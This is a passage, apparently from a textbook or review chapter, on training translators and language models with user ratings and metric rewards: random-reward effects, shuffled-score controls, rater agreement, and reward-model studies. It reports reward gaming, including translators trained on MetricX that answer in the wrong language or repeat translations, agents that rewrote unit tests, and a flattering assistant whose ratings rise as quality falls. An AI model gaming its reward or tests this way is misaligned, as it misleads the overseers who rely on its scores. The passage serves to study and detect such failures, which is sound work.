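Choshen and colleagues trained a translation system that gained practically as much from a constant reward as from BLEU, perhaps because training concentrated probability on words that were already likely. This result challenges the assumption behind all of the reasoning above, that a system improves because it uses the information in its scores.

Suppose the translator gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, every output gets a score of 1, and there is no baseline. The translator samples the likely word 90% of the time, and each time the update raises that word's logit a little. When it samples the unlikely word instead, the update raises that word's logit nine times as much. The two effects cancel on average. But each context comes up only a handful of times, so in most contexts the unlikely word is never sampled and the likely word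 becomes more probable.

Informative rewards do not always overcome this. Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715 word pieces, with starting probabilities from a real translator. The correct word received a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely words received 1, and the rest received 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. In their real translator, when the correct word wasn't already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. The simulation seems to show the stalling that Shang and colleagues later analysed, since the ten likely words were mediocre outputs that absorbed the probability.

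Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied that sharpening and improvement are separate effects. The table shows what happened when they adapted a translator to TED talks.

| Training signal | BLEU afterwards | Rise in the probability of the most likely word |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.35 | – |
| constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU minus its running average | 24.53 | 95% |
| BLEU, comparing five samples per sentence | 27.08 | 104% |

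The constant reward sharpened the distribution the most but brought no improvement, so sharpening can't explain the gains in the other rows. The baseline added almost two points to the gain from the same scores. Choshen and colleagues had found the opposite. Subtracting a constant to bring the expected reward to zero stopped their translator from learning, which they took as a sign that the reward wasn't driving the improvement.

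Heidelberg University's review supports Kiegeland and Kreutzer's explanation that scores help mainly when the system has something new to learn from them. It reports large gains in studies where a system moved to a new kind of text, but only marginal gains in a 2018 study that started with well-tuned translation systems.

### Random rewards in language models

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test set rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

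The review describes three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues suspect *clipping*, a limit on how far one update may change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a word at 0.9 never reaches the limit. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

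A second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In a repeat of the original comparison, rewards for wrong answers also raised Qwen's accuracy, but on a benchmark free of problems it had seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Qwen also did much worse when prompts used its official chat format. Its measured starting accuracy therefore probably understated its ability, and part of the gain may have come from getting used to the format.

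*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead explains the effect of random rewards by the strength of the model. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so random rewards do it less damage. The paper argues that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that contamination doesn't explain its results, because its training data don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math.

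In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised, and rewarded answers by coin toss. They also proved that a coin-toss reward carries no information about which answers are correct.

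A copy from the end of general training started at 2.5% accuracy and gained, on average, 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. A copy from slightly later, after some training on higher-quality data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards. Leaked test problems can't explain that result. When Mao and colleagues trained the two copies on identical answers with identical random rewards, the later copy still gained more, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't fully explain the difference.

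The prompt also mattered. In one test, the researchers replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training apparently made the model better at using an ability it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be superficial, and that the model may, for example, have learned to produce answers more reliably.

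### A control run with shuffled scores

A control run for a system trained on user scores uses the same starting model, inputs, settings and number of updates, but its scores contain no information about the outputs. The table shows the results of such runs in the studies above, in BLEU points for the translation systems and percentage points of accuracy for the language models.

| Study and system | Gain from informative scores | Gain from uninformative scores |
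|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues, translator | 0.42 | 0.41 (constant) |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, translator on new kind of text | 4.5 | 0.09 (constant) |
| *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.1 | 21.4 (random) |
| Mao and colleagues, OLMo-2 after general training | 79.5 | 4.3 (random) |

Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points Qwen gained depended on the rewards being correct. Without the second column of gains, readers could credit the whole improvement to correct rewards.

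A constant score is the simplest control, but it works only if the algorithm has no running average or critic to cancel it. Shuffled scores avoid this problem. Each output gets a score that a rater gave to another output, so the scores keep their average and spread but lose their connection to quality. If the system produces several outputs per input, the designer should shuffle the scores among those outputs, which preserves differences in average score between inputs. With one output per input, the scores have to come from other inputs, preferably similar ones.

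The control needs computing time but no new ratings, because it can reuse scores that raters have already given. It also has to use the same rule for choosing which version of the model to keep as the run it is compared with, because picking the best of many versions on a test set produces an apparent gain even if the scores are random.

One control run with random rewards is not enough to detect their effect. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with the later copy of OLMo-2, four of eight runs with random rewards reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and those four accounted for most of the average gain. If half of all runs behave like those four, a designer will miss the effect half the time with one run and about 3% of the time with five. Designers also can't assume that a result from a related system will hold for theirs, because across twelve copies from the same later stage of training, the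 average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

For systems that sample their outputs, a first check that takes less compute is to lower the *temperature*, a sampling setting. Lowering it makes sampling favour likely words more strongly, which sharpens the output distribution without any training. If the starting model at a lower temperature does as well as the trained one, the improvement may come only from sharpening. Choshen and colleagues cite an earlier study of text generation in which this adjustment matched the gains from a much more elaborate training method.

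Shuffling removes the errors in the scores along with the correct information, so the designer has to compare the runs on an independent measure of quality as well as on the received score. In the example of the flattering assistant, a run on real ratings ends with an average rating of 0.80 and a quality of 0.50. Runs on shuffled ratings would, on average, stay near the starting values of 0.75 for rating and 0.60 for quality. Training on the real ratings clearly changed the assistant, raising its average rating but lowering its quality.

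## Collecting ratings from real users and raters

Designers who train a system on real ratings must choose who rates, what scale they use, whether to ask for ratings or infer them from behaviour, and whether the system learns from the ratings directly or from a reward model fitted to them. Two translation studies from 2018 tested most of these options, one with ratings from shoppers and the other with ratings from students.

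### Customers and professionals

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from customers of eBay, which translated its sellers' English product titles into Spanish. When customers moved the mouse over a translated title, they saw the English original and an invitation to rate the translation out of five stars. The site didn't explain what each number of stars meant. eBay collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. The researchers averaged the ratings of each title, but two thirds of the titles had only one rating. About 58% of the titles ended up with five stars.

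The researchers checked these ratings in two ways. First, three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, following written instructions to put correct and complete information ahead of style. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). They also hardly agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This measure treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so small differences may explain part of the low figure. Second, three other annotators said whether they agreed with each of 2,000 customer ratings. Their kappa on this simpler question was higher, at 0.45. By majority vote they accepted only 42% of the ratings, and they rejected mostly the low ones.

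One of those low ratings shows how hard it is to tell whether the customers or the annotators were right. A translated title for bean seeds averaged one star from customers and 4.66 from annotators. The original title lists three varieties: yellow Berggold, Purple King and green Top Crop. The translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple variety to the green one, so the annotators may have been too generous.

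Customers may also have been rating something other than the translation, which would be a systematic error. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues couldn't rule out that the photograph, the product or a disappointing purchase had influenced the star ratings.

Professional raters with clear instructions don't always agree much better. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had three professional translators mark the errors in each translation, then compared two systems at a time to see whether the translators' marks favoured the same one. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. The researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which made agreement harder, but they also left out one Chinese-English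 annotator whose marks were very different from the others'.

The raters' skill affects what they notice. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the errors that highly skilled translators marked with the official annotation from a WMT contest. The skilled translators found 90% of the errors in the official annotation, but it covered only 21% of theirs. Another group of annotators, who used a method similar to WMT's, covered 52% of the skilled translators' errors, and two automatic error detectors covered 33 to 44%. A gap this large means that the choice of raters can matter as much as the choice of method, although a longer list of errors isn't necessarily more accurate.

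Having raters revise error marks can improve them. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that two separate groups of raters agreed better after raters revised an existing set of marks, whether their own or someone else's. The risk is that raters accept marks that are wrong. When the researchers planted false errors in the first set, raters removed most of them, but a minority of raters often left them in.

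### Five points or a choice between two

Many researchers expect people to compare two outputs more reliably than they can score one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with students who were fluent in German and English. They took 400 sentences from TED talks and two English translations of each, similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen others compared the translations in pairs and could answer "no preference". Neither group saw a reference translation. A quarter of the items appeared twice so that the researchers could measure whether students agreed with themselves as well as with each other.

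| Type of rating | Alpha between raters | Average alpha within raters |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Comparison | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Comparison, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The students who compared translations found the task slightly easier than those who gave points. They also repeated their own answers more often, though this second difference wasn't statistically significant, and they agreed with each other no better. Comparisons were hardest when both translations were similar or similarly bad, and the form had no option for marking both as bad. Five-point ratings were difficult because the students had to weigh different kinds of error and judge long sentences with only a few, serious mistakes.

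Later studies have had better results with comparisons. In Song and colleagues' study, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese-English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English-German when translators marked errors in two translations side by side instead of one at a time. They were also much more likely to mark an error in both translations if both contained it, with consistency rising from 27% to 68% for Chinese-English and from 45% to 79% for English-German. But when they only had to say which translation was better, alpha was 0.24 for both language pairs, barely higher than for translations seen one at a time. Much of the benefit seems to come from looking for specific errors while comparing.

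Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when built from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's *W*, where 1 means identical rankings). The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. A comparison shows which painting is better but not whether either is good, so the researchers used the paintings on whose ratings the experts agreed to put the whole ranking on a 1–5 scale.

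Developers of language models mostly use comparisons, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training reward models on them as common practice. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer won. A slight preference then counts as much as a strong one, though it is probably less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, and their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

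Comparisons also require a product to show at least two outputs, and a translation service normally shows only one. When a system learns from ordinary use, a rating of that single output may be all that users can reasonably give.

### One harsh rater and one lenient rater

Standardising the students' five-point ratings increased their agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. The procedure replaces each rating $r$ with

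$$z = \frac{r - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the average of that rater's own ratings and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose a harsh rater and a lenient one, neither of whom reads German, rate four translations of the headline about the thunderstorm over the capital.

| Translation | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Harsh, standardised | Lenient, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm over the desert | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
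| heavy storm over the capital | 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| heavy thunderstorm above the capital | 1 | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| over the capital heavy thunderstorm | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

The harsh rater's average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. For the lenient rater, they are 4.5 and 0.5.

If each translation had only one rating, an unstandardised rating would depend mostly on who gave it. The lenient rater's 4 for the scrambled translation is higher than the harsh rater's 3 for "heavy storm over the capital". The difference between the two raters' averages accounts for 71% of the variance in the eight ratings. Standardising removes that difference and corrects for how widely each rater spreads the scores, so one point from the lenient rater counts as much as two from the harsh one.

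After standardising, the raters still disagree about "storm" and "above", and only more ratings can average that out. Both raters also missed that "desert" is wrong, and rescaling can't correct a mistake they share. Standardising doesn't fix a nonlinear scale either. If a rater gives 5 to everything from decent to perfect, the differences within that range are lost.

Standardising can introduce an error. If the harsh rater received worse translations, the low average would be accurate, and subtracting it would make poor translations look as good as the other rater's better ones. Assigning translations to raters at random avoids this, provided each rater gets enough of them. The method therefore suits paid raters better than shoppers, since a customer who rates a single title has no spread to divide by. It also assumes that a rater's standards stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference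 Data* considers whether they might shift during annotation, for example with working conditions, which one average per rater wouldn't correct for.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Keeping only the most consistent half of the students raised agreement on standardised ratings from 0.28 to 0.51. Research on chatbot ratings suggests that removing unreliable raters can also change what the ratings measure.

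Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases where a person had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of scored conversations with chatbots, they found 683 such pairs of scores. In 20% of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting. The researchers concluded that people often have no opinion about such content and give a number because the form requires one.

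In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the rate of inconsistency was 36% across 673 pairs of ratings. But in 392 of the 673 pairs, the two requests really differed in harmfulness, so some difference in score was correct. Of the 281 pairs with equivalent requests, 29% had ratings more than 15 points apart. One person gave 100 to instructions for disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

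Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent raters were more permissive. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This link may be partly arithmetical, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A designer who filters for consistency gets stricter ratings, which may or may not be closer to the objective. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

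They also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent from their demographics, politics, psychology and behaviour, and found no strong predictors. Designers therefore can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, but they can repeat a small share of items in each rater's workload, as the 2018 study did, and read the items on which people contradict themselves. If those items are mostly greetings, designers should stop asking raters to judge greetings.

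However, repeated items don't catch raters who consistently misread the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, among other methods, interviewing raters about how they understand the question.

### Learning from eBay's stars

The eBay researchers trained their translator on a log of old translations and ratings, because the company wanted to test any new version before customers saw it. A log contains no scores for new outputs, so the translator couldn't try alternatives. The simplest method maximises the average of each logged translation's score times its current probability:

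$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} R_h\, P_\theta(y_h \mid x_h).$$

Here $H$ is the number of logged translations, and $R_h$ is the rating of translation $y_h$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Because no rating is negative, the translator can increase this average by making every logged translation more probable, including the bad ones. Dividing by the total probability of the logged translations counteracts this:

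$$\frac{\sum_h R_h\, P_\theta(y_h \mid x_h)}{\sum_h P_\theta(y_h \mid x_h)}.$$

Suppose the log contains one translation with a score of 1 and another with a score of 0.2, each with a probability of 0.5. The first formula gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.60. If the probability of the worse translation increases to 0.9, the value of the first formula rises to 0.34, but the value of the second falls to 0.49. In practice, the researchers computed the total over small batches of translations and subtracted a running average from the scores.

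The translator had never trained on product titles. The table shows its BLEU score on a test set of 1,000 titles after different kinds of training.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings | 28.19 |
| Star ratings, shuffled among translations | 28.19 |
| Star ratings and a reward model | 28.41 |
| Imitation of all logged translations | 34.47 |
| Imitation of translations with five stars | 34.35 |
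| Imitation of a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Training on real ratings did exactly as well as training on shuffled ones, so the translator learned nothing useful from the real ratings that BLEU could measure. The large gains came from imitation, which ignores the ratings and treats the logged translations as if they were references. The logged translations came from eBay's own production system, so the translator learned how that system wrote product titles. Selecting the translations with five stars made no significant difference compared with selecting at random. Without that comparison, the six-point gain would have looked like a success for user feedback.

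Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tested whether the algorithm was at fault by replacing the stars with BLEU scores on other product titles. BLEU on the test set rose to 30.19, while shuffled BLEU scores left it at 28.20. The method could therefore learn from a log if the scores contained information about quality.

The reward model failed in a different way, by greatly overestimating translations with serious faults. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with customers' actual ratings, compared with 0.87 for a similar model trained to predict BLEU. Training the translator with the reward model raised its predicted rating by about 1.5 points on a scale of 100. But the number of edits needed to turn its output into the reference (the translation edit rate, or TER) also rose, from 58 to 64 per hundred words.

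### Searches and clicks

eBay also had information that customers gave without being asked. When someone searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the site logged the query and the title. The researchers assumed that a good translation of a clicked title would use the customer's own words. They discarded searches where the query needed no translation or hardly matched the English title, which left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

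The score, called query recall, was the share of the query's words that appeared in the translated title. For example, one customer searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock). The translated title contained *bicicleta* but used *cerradura*, the word for a door lock, instead of *candado*, so the score was 0.5. The published formula divides by the length of the title, but the example fits only if the divisor is the number of words in the query.

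This signal has two advantages over stars. Shoppers want to find something, so they have a reason to choose their search words well. The words also show which part of a title should change. The researchers could therefore reward individual words in new translations that the system sampled, as long as they had the query. They also trained the translator to imitate the logged translations, since otherwise it would have learned to write titles consisting only of search words.

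| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 46.0 |
| Imitation of logged translations | 34.39 | 63.2 |
| Imitation and rewards for query words | 34.52 | 68.1 |

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues report gains of 6 BLEU points and 22 points of recall over the untrained system, which they present as a success. Imitation alone accounts for nearly all of the BLEU gain. The customers' words added a tiny but statistically significant 0.13 BLEU points and about 5 points of recall. Training rewarded recall, so the rise in recall shows that the method worked but doesn't show that customers found the titles better.

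The sample translations contain both kinds of change. In a title about makeup, the trained system correctly called the brushes *brochas*, as customers did. But it translated "foundation" as *fundación*, which means a charitable foundation, where the logged translation had the correct *base*. In another title, it took the word *para* ("for") from a query about shoe boxes but left out the word for "women".

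### Yes-or-no questions about parts of an output

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) designed a form to collect the kind of word-level feedback that the eBay translator got by accident from query words. A *semantic parser* turns a question into a formal query that a computer can run on a database, here the geographical database OpenStreetMap. Ordinary users can't read the query, and they can't easily check an answer such as the database's count of 951 for "How many hotels are there in Paris?"

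The form broke the query into short statements, which users marked "yes" or "no". For the question about hotels, one statement would give the town as Paris and another would give the kind of place as a hotel. When a user moved the mouse over a database term, the form showed its description. A program then linked each answer to the part of the query it concerned, so a parser that chose the right town but the wrong kind of place would score 1 for the first part and 0 for the second.

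Nine users judged 995 queries, taking an average of 16.4 seconds per query, or about four and a half hours in total. They marked 531 of the queries as entirely correct. Lawrence and Riezler then used the log to improve a parser they had trained on 2,000 questions paired with correct queries. They measured success by the F1 score of the parser's answers. "Reweighting" in the table means dividing by the probability of the logged outputs, as in the eBay study.

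| Training | Gain with 995 human judgements | Gain with 22,765 simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of entirely correct queries | 0.34 | 5.77 |
| One score per query | 0.59 | 4.35 |
| Scores for parts | 0.66 | 6.40 |
| Scores for parts, with reweighting | 0.99 | 6.96 |

The parser scored 57.45 before learning from human feedback. The best method raised this by about one point, a significant improvement over both the starting parser and imitation. Scores for parts of a query helped because they let the parser learn from the 464 queries that were only partly right. In nine out of ten cases, the improved parser corrected a database term. For example, when asked about a florist in Manchester, the original parser searched for land used for shops in general.

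The larger gains in the last column suggest that more feedback would help. They are probably an upper estimate, though, because that feedback came from a program that compared each part with the correct query and didn't make the kinds of mistakes people make. The method also depends on splitting an output into parts that people can judge separately, which is easy for a database query but much harder for the tone of a letter.

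### Learning directly or through a reward model

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used the students' ratings to compare two ways of learning from feedback. In the first, called direct learning, the translator learned from the log of 800 translations and their average ratings. In the second, the researchers trained a reward model on the ratings, then had the translator sample new translations and learn from the reward model's scores. The reward model can score any number of new translations, but the translator also learns from the reward model's mistakes.

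For five-point ratings, the reward model learned to predict the average standardised rating. For comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each translation a score $\hat r$ and sets the probability that people prefer the first of two translations to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y_1)}}{e^{\hat r(y_1)} + e^{\hat r(y_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities they imply match the shares of raters who preferred each translation. For example, if two translations score 1.5 and 0.5, there is a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first.

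The researchers tested the reward models on other translations by correlating the predicted scores with TER. The model trained on five-point ratings reached 0.22 in the right direction, and the one trained on comparisons reached 0.13. Both correlations are weak, but the translator still improved from its initial BLEU score of 27.0 on TED talks.

| Training method | BLEU with human feedback | BLEU with simulated feedback |
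|---|---|---|
| Direct learning from 800 scored translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Human ratings did almost as well as simulated ones based on BLEU, so the small number of rated translations probably limited the gains more than the students' disagreements did. With unlimited BLEU scores for its own samples, the translator reached 32.5 BLEU. Using only the eight most consistent raters greatly increased agreement, but it improved the reward model's correlation only slightly, to 0.23, and left the translator's BLEU score practically unchanged at 28.1.

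Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler attribute their success after the failure at eBay to more reliable ratings. This is plausible, because their raters had one clear task and each score averaged several people's ratings. But the gain of 1.1 points doesn't come from the ratings alone. To keep the reward model from memorising 800 translations, the researchers also trained it on 90,000 translations of other texts, with BLEU as the score, and drew 80% of its training examples from that set. They report no reward model trained only on the BLEU-scored texts and no run with shuffled ratings, so it's unclear how much the students' ratings contributed. The comparison with direct learning also isn't quite fair, because direct learning didn't use the extra data.

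A reward model still has a clear advantage when ratings are scarce, because it can score outputs that nobody has rated. But it only works if the ratings are predictable, and eBay's star ratings weren't. Designers can easily check whether ratings are predictable before training anything else, by testing the reward model on held-out ratings.

### BLEU as the judge again

In both translation studies, people supplied the training scores, but researchers counted training as successful if it brought the system's output closer to reference translations, as measured by BLEU, TER and similar metrics. This evaluation reintroduced the equality assumption that the researchers had removed from training.

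This affects several of the conclusions. If customers had taught the eBay translator to write titles that they liked better but that differed from the references, BLEU would have shown no gain. The failure of the star ratings is still credible, because bilingual annotators found the same ratings unrelated to quality. The preference for five-point ratings over comparisons is less secure. The researchers judged the reward models by TER, so they didn't test which one better predicted people's judgments of new translations. A gain of 1.1 BLEU points is also well below the WMT organisers' threshold of three points.

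An evaluation that avoids the problem would have people compare the system's outputs before and after training, on inputs that neither version saw in training. The judges shouldn't know which version produced which output, and they shouldn't be the people who supplied the training ratings, since the system may have learned those people's mistakes. If the objective is accurate translation, the judges have to read both languages. The comparison should also include a version trained on shuffled ratings.

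Song and colleagues found that asking translators only which of two translations is better costs about a third less than having them mark errors, and ranks systems about as dependably, though marking errors side by side reveals small differences better. Single judgements agree so poorly that the evaluation needs many of them. Designers need about 780 independent comparisons, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer the new version 55% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

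When people use the output for a task, designers can also measure whether they succeed at it. Lawrence and Riezler came close to this by checking the parser's answers instead of comparing its queries with correct ones, although they still needed correct queries to know the right answers. eBay could have randomly assigned customers to see titles from the old or new translator and compared how often each group found and kept what they were looking for. Without such a trial, bilingual judges could still have compared the two translators blind on eBay's test set of 1,000 titles, which was large enough if no more than about a fifth of the pairs were ties.

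## Detecting a score that rises while quality does not

A blind comparison of the system before and after training shows whether it improved overall. If it didn't, the designers also need to know when the received score stopped tracking quality, because a version from the middle of the run may be better than both the first and the last. To find that point, they have to measure quality during training with something the learner never trains on.

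### Why agreement can vanish during training

A check made before training covers the starting system's outputs. Training changes those outputs and favours the ones the score overrates.

Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of a high-scoring output's advantage then comes from error, so quality rises half as fast as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that such errors can't make quality fall.

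A fall in quality requires a different kind of error, such as a rare fault that the metric rewards. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a fault that earns a higher score than any good output. A check of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no faulty outputs, so the metric may look excellent. But if the system generates 1,000 outputs for an input and keeps the one with the highest score, it returns a faulty one 63% of the time. Policy gradient training shifts toward faulty outputs more gradually, making them more probable each time it samples one.

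A metric can also go wrong by extending a pattern too far. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better. The model learns to reward length, and training then pushes the system to write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

### Google's translator

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) contains an early case with human ratings. After supervised training, Google's researchers trained the system further on GLEU, the same kind of overlap score that Kreutzer and colleagues later used for their simulated user. They kept a small weight on the supervised objective and stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer improved. People fluent in English and French then rated French translations of 500 English sentences side by side, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

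| Translations | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before training on GLEU | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after training on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The researchers offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences were too few, the gain of 0.81 BLEU points was too small for people to notice, or BLEU didn't match quality as people judge it. The first neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher than the phrase-based one, so at the same rate a gain of 0.81 BLEU points would be worth very roughly 0.14 rating points. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 500 sentences has a standard error of 0.045, and a gain of 0.14 should have shown up. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the raters could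 easily have missed it.

The result is therefore moderate evidence that the training improved only BLEU, and no evidence that it made the translations worse. Google's researchers left this kind of training out of their experiments on production data because of this doubt.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Summarisation is a clearer case. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared systems trained on reference summaries, on ROUGE, and on both. Five raters scored each system's summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which system had produced them. The system trained only on ROUGE had the highest scores on two versions of ROUGE and the least readable summaries. The system trained on both got the highest human scores for readability and relevance, and it still scored higher on ROUGE than the system trained only on reference summaries. Training on reference summaries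 as well as ROUGE evidently kept the summaries from becoming less grammatical as their overlap with the references increased.

*Answers Unite!* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both reward and evaluation probably amplifies its faults. The study's human raters found summaries significantly more relevant after training that used other metrics. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people preferred summaries from a system trained on a reward model of human preferences to those from one trained on ROUGE.

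Reinforcement learning didn't always harm readability. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used it to choose which sentences of an article to rewrite. Human raters ranked its summaries above an earlier system's on relevance and readability. The learner only selected sentences, so it had little opportunity to write bad ones, which may explain the difference. But the comparison was with another group's system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

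### An exploit that the models never learned

A flaw in a metric does no harm until a model learns to exploit it. In the blog post *Whence your reward function?*, Daumé (2016) recalls that his group designed a reward called Latency-Bleu for simultaneous interpretation, and six months later noticed a very simple way to game it. He was "disappointed that the models never learned that exploit".

Daumé doesn't describe the exploit. Perhaps it was so improbable at the start that the models never sampled it. If so, a longer run or a system with more varied outputs might still find it. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on training machine translation models, lists learners in other fields that found such exploits, including agents that looped around waypoints and agents that rewrote unit tests.

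### Translators trained on learned metrics

Recent translation research often replaces BLEU with metrics trained on human judgements. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) explains that these metrics can give a high score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. Some need no reference at all, so developers can train on any text in the source language, but then nothing checks the output against a known correct translation.

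In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model that translates between about 100 languages. They trained it on scores from MetricX-24, a leading learned metric, computed without reference translations. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 8% before training to 92% afterwards.

MetricX could not detect whether a translation was in the language the user had requested. In one example, where the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08, both nearly perfect on a scale from −25 to 0. A Chinese translation with invented extra content scored higher than either, at −2.05. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, exploited MetricX in another way, by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also use a reference translation,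 and it apparently processed the second copy as one.

To repair the reward, Liu and colleagues gave the lowest possible score to any output that a language identification program judged to be in the wrong language. They also added a score for *word alignment*, which measures how many words in the source and the translation have a counterpart in the other. The table shows the results for translation into seven test languages. xCOMET is another learned metric, here with outputs in the wrong language set to the minimum score, and spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words.

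| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The error and length figures are averages over all the test translations, whose references averaged 62 tokens.

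The third row is more worrying for a designer because its fault is harder to spot than Korean where there should be Chinese, which anyone would notice after reading a few outputs. After the language check was added, xCOMET rose by 3.5 points while spBLEU fell by 5.1, and Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to superfluous content. A designer who used one learned metric for training and another for evaluation would have counted this run as a success. Without the language check, xCOMET would not even have revealed the wrong language, since it scored the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. spBLEU revealed both faults because it is a simple word-overlap metric and fails in different ways from learned metrics.

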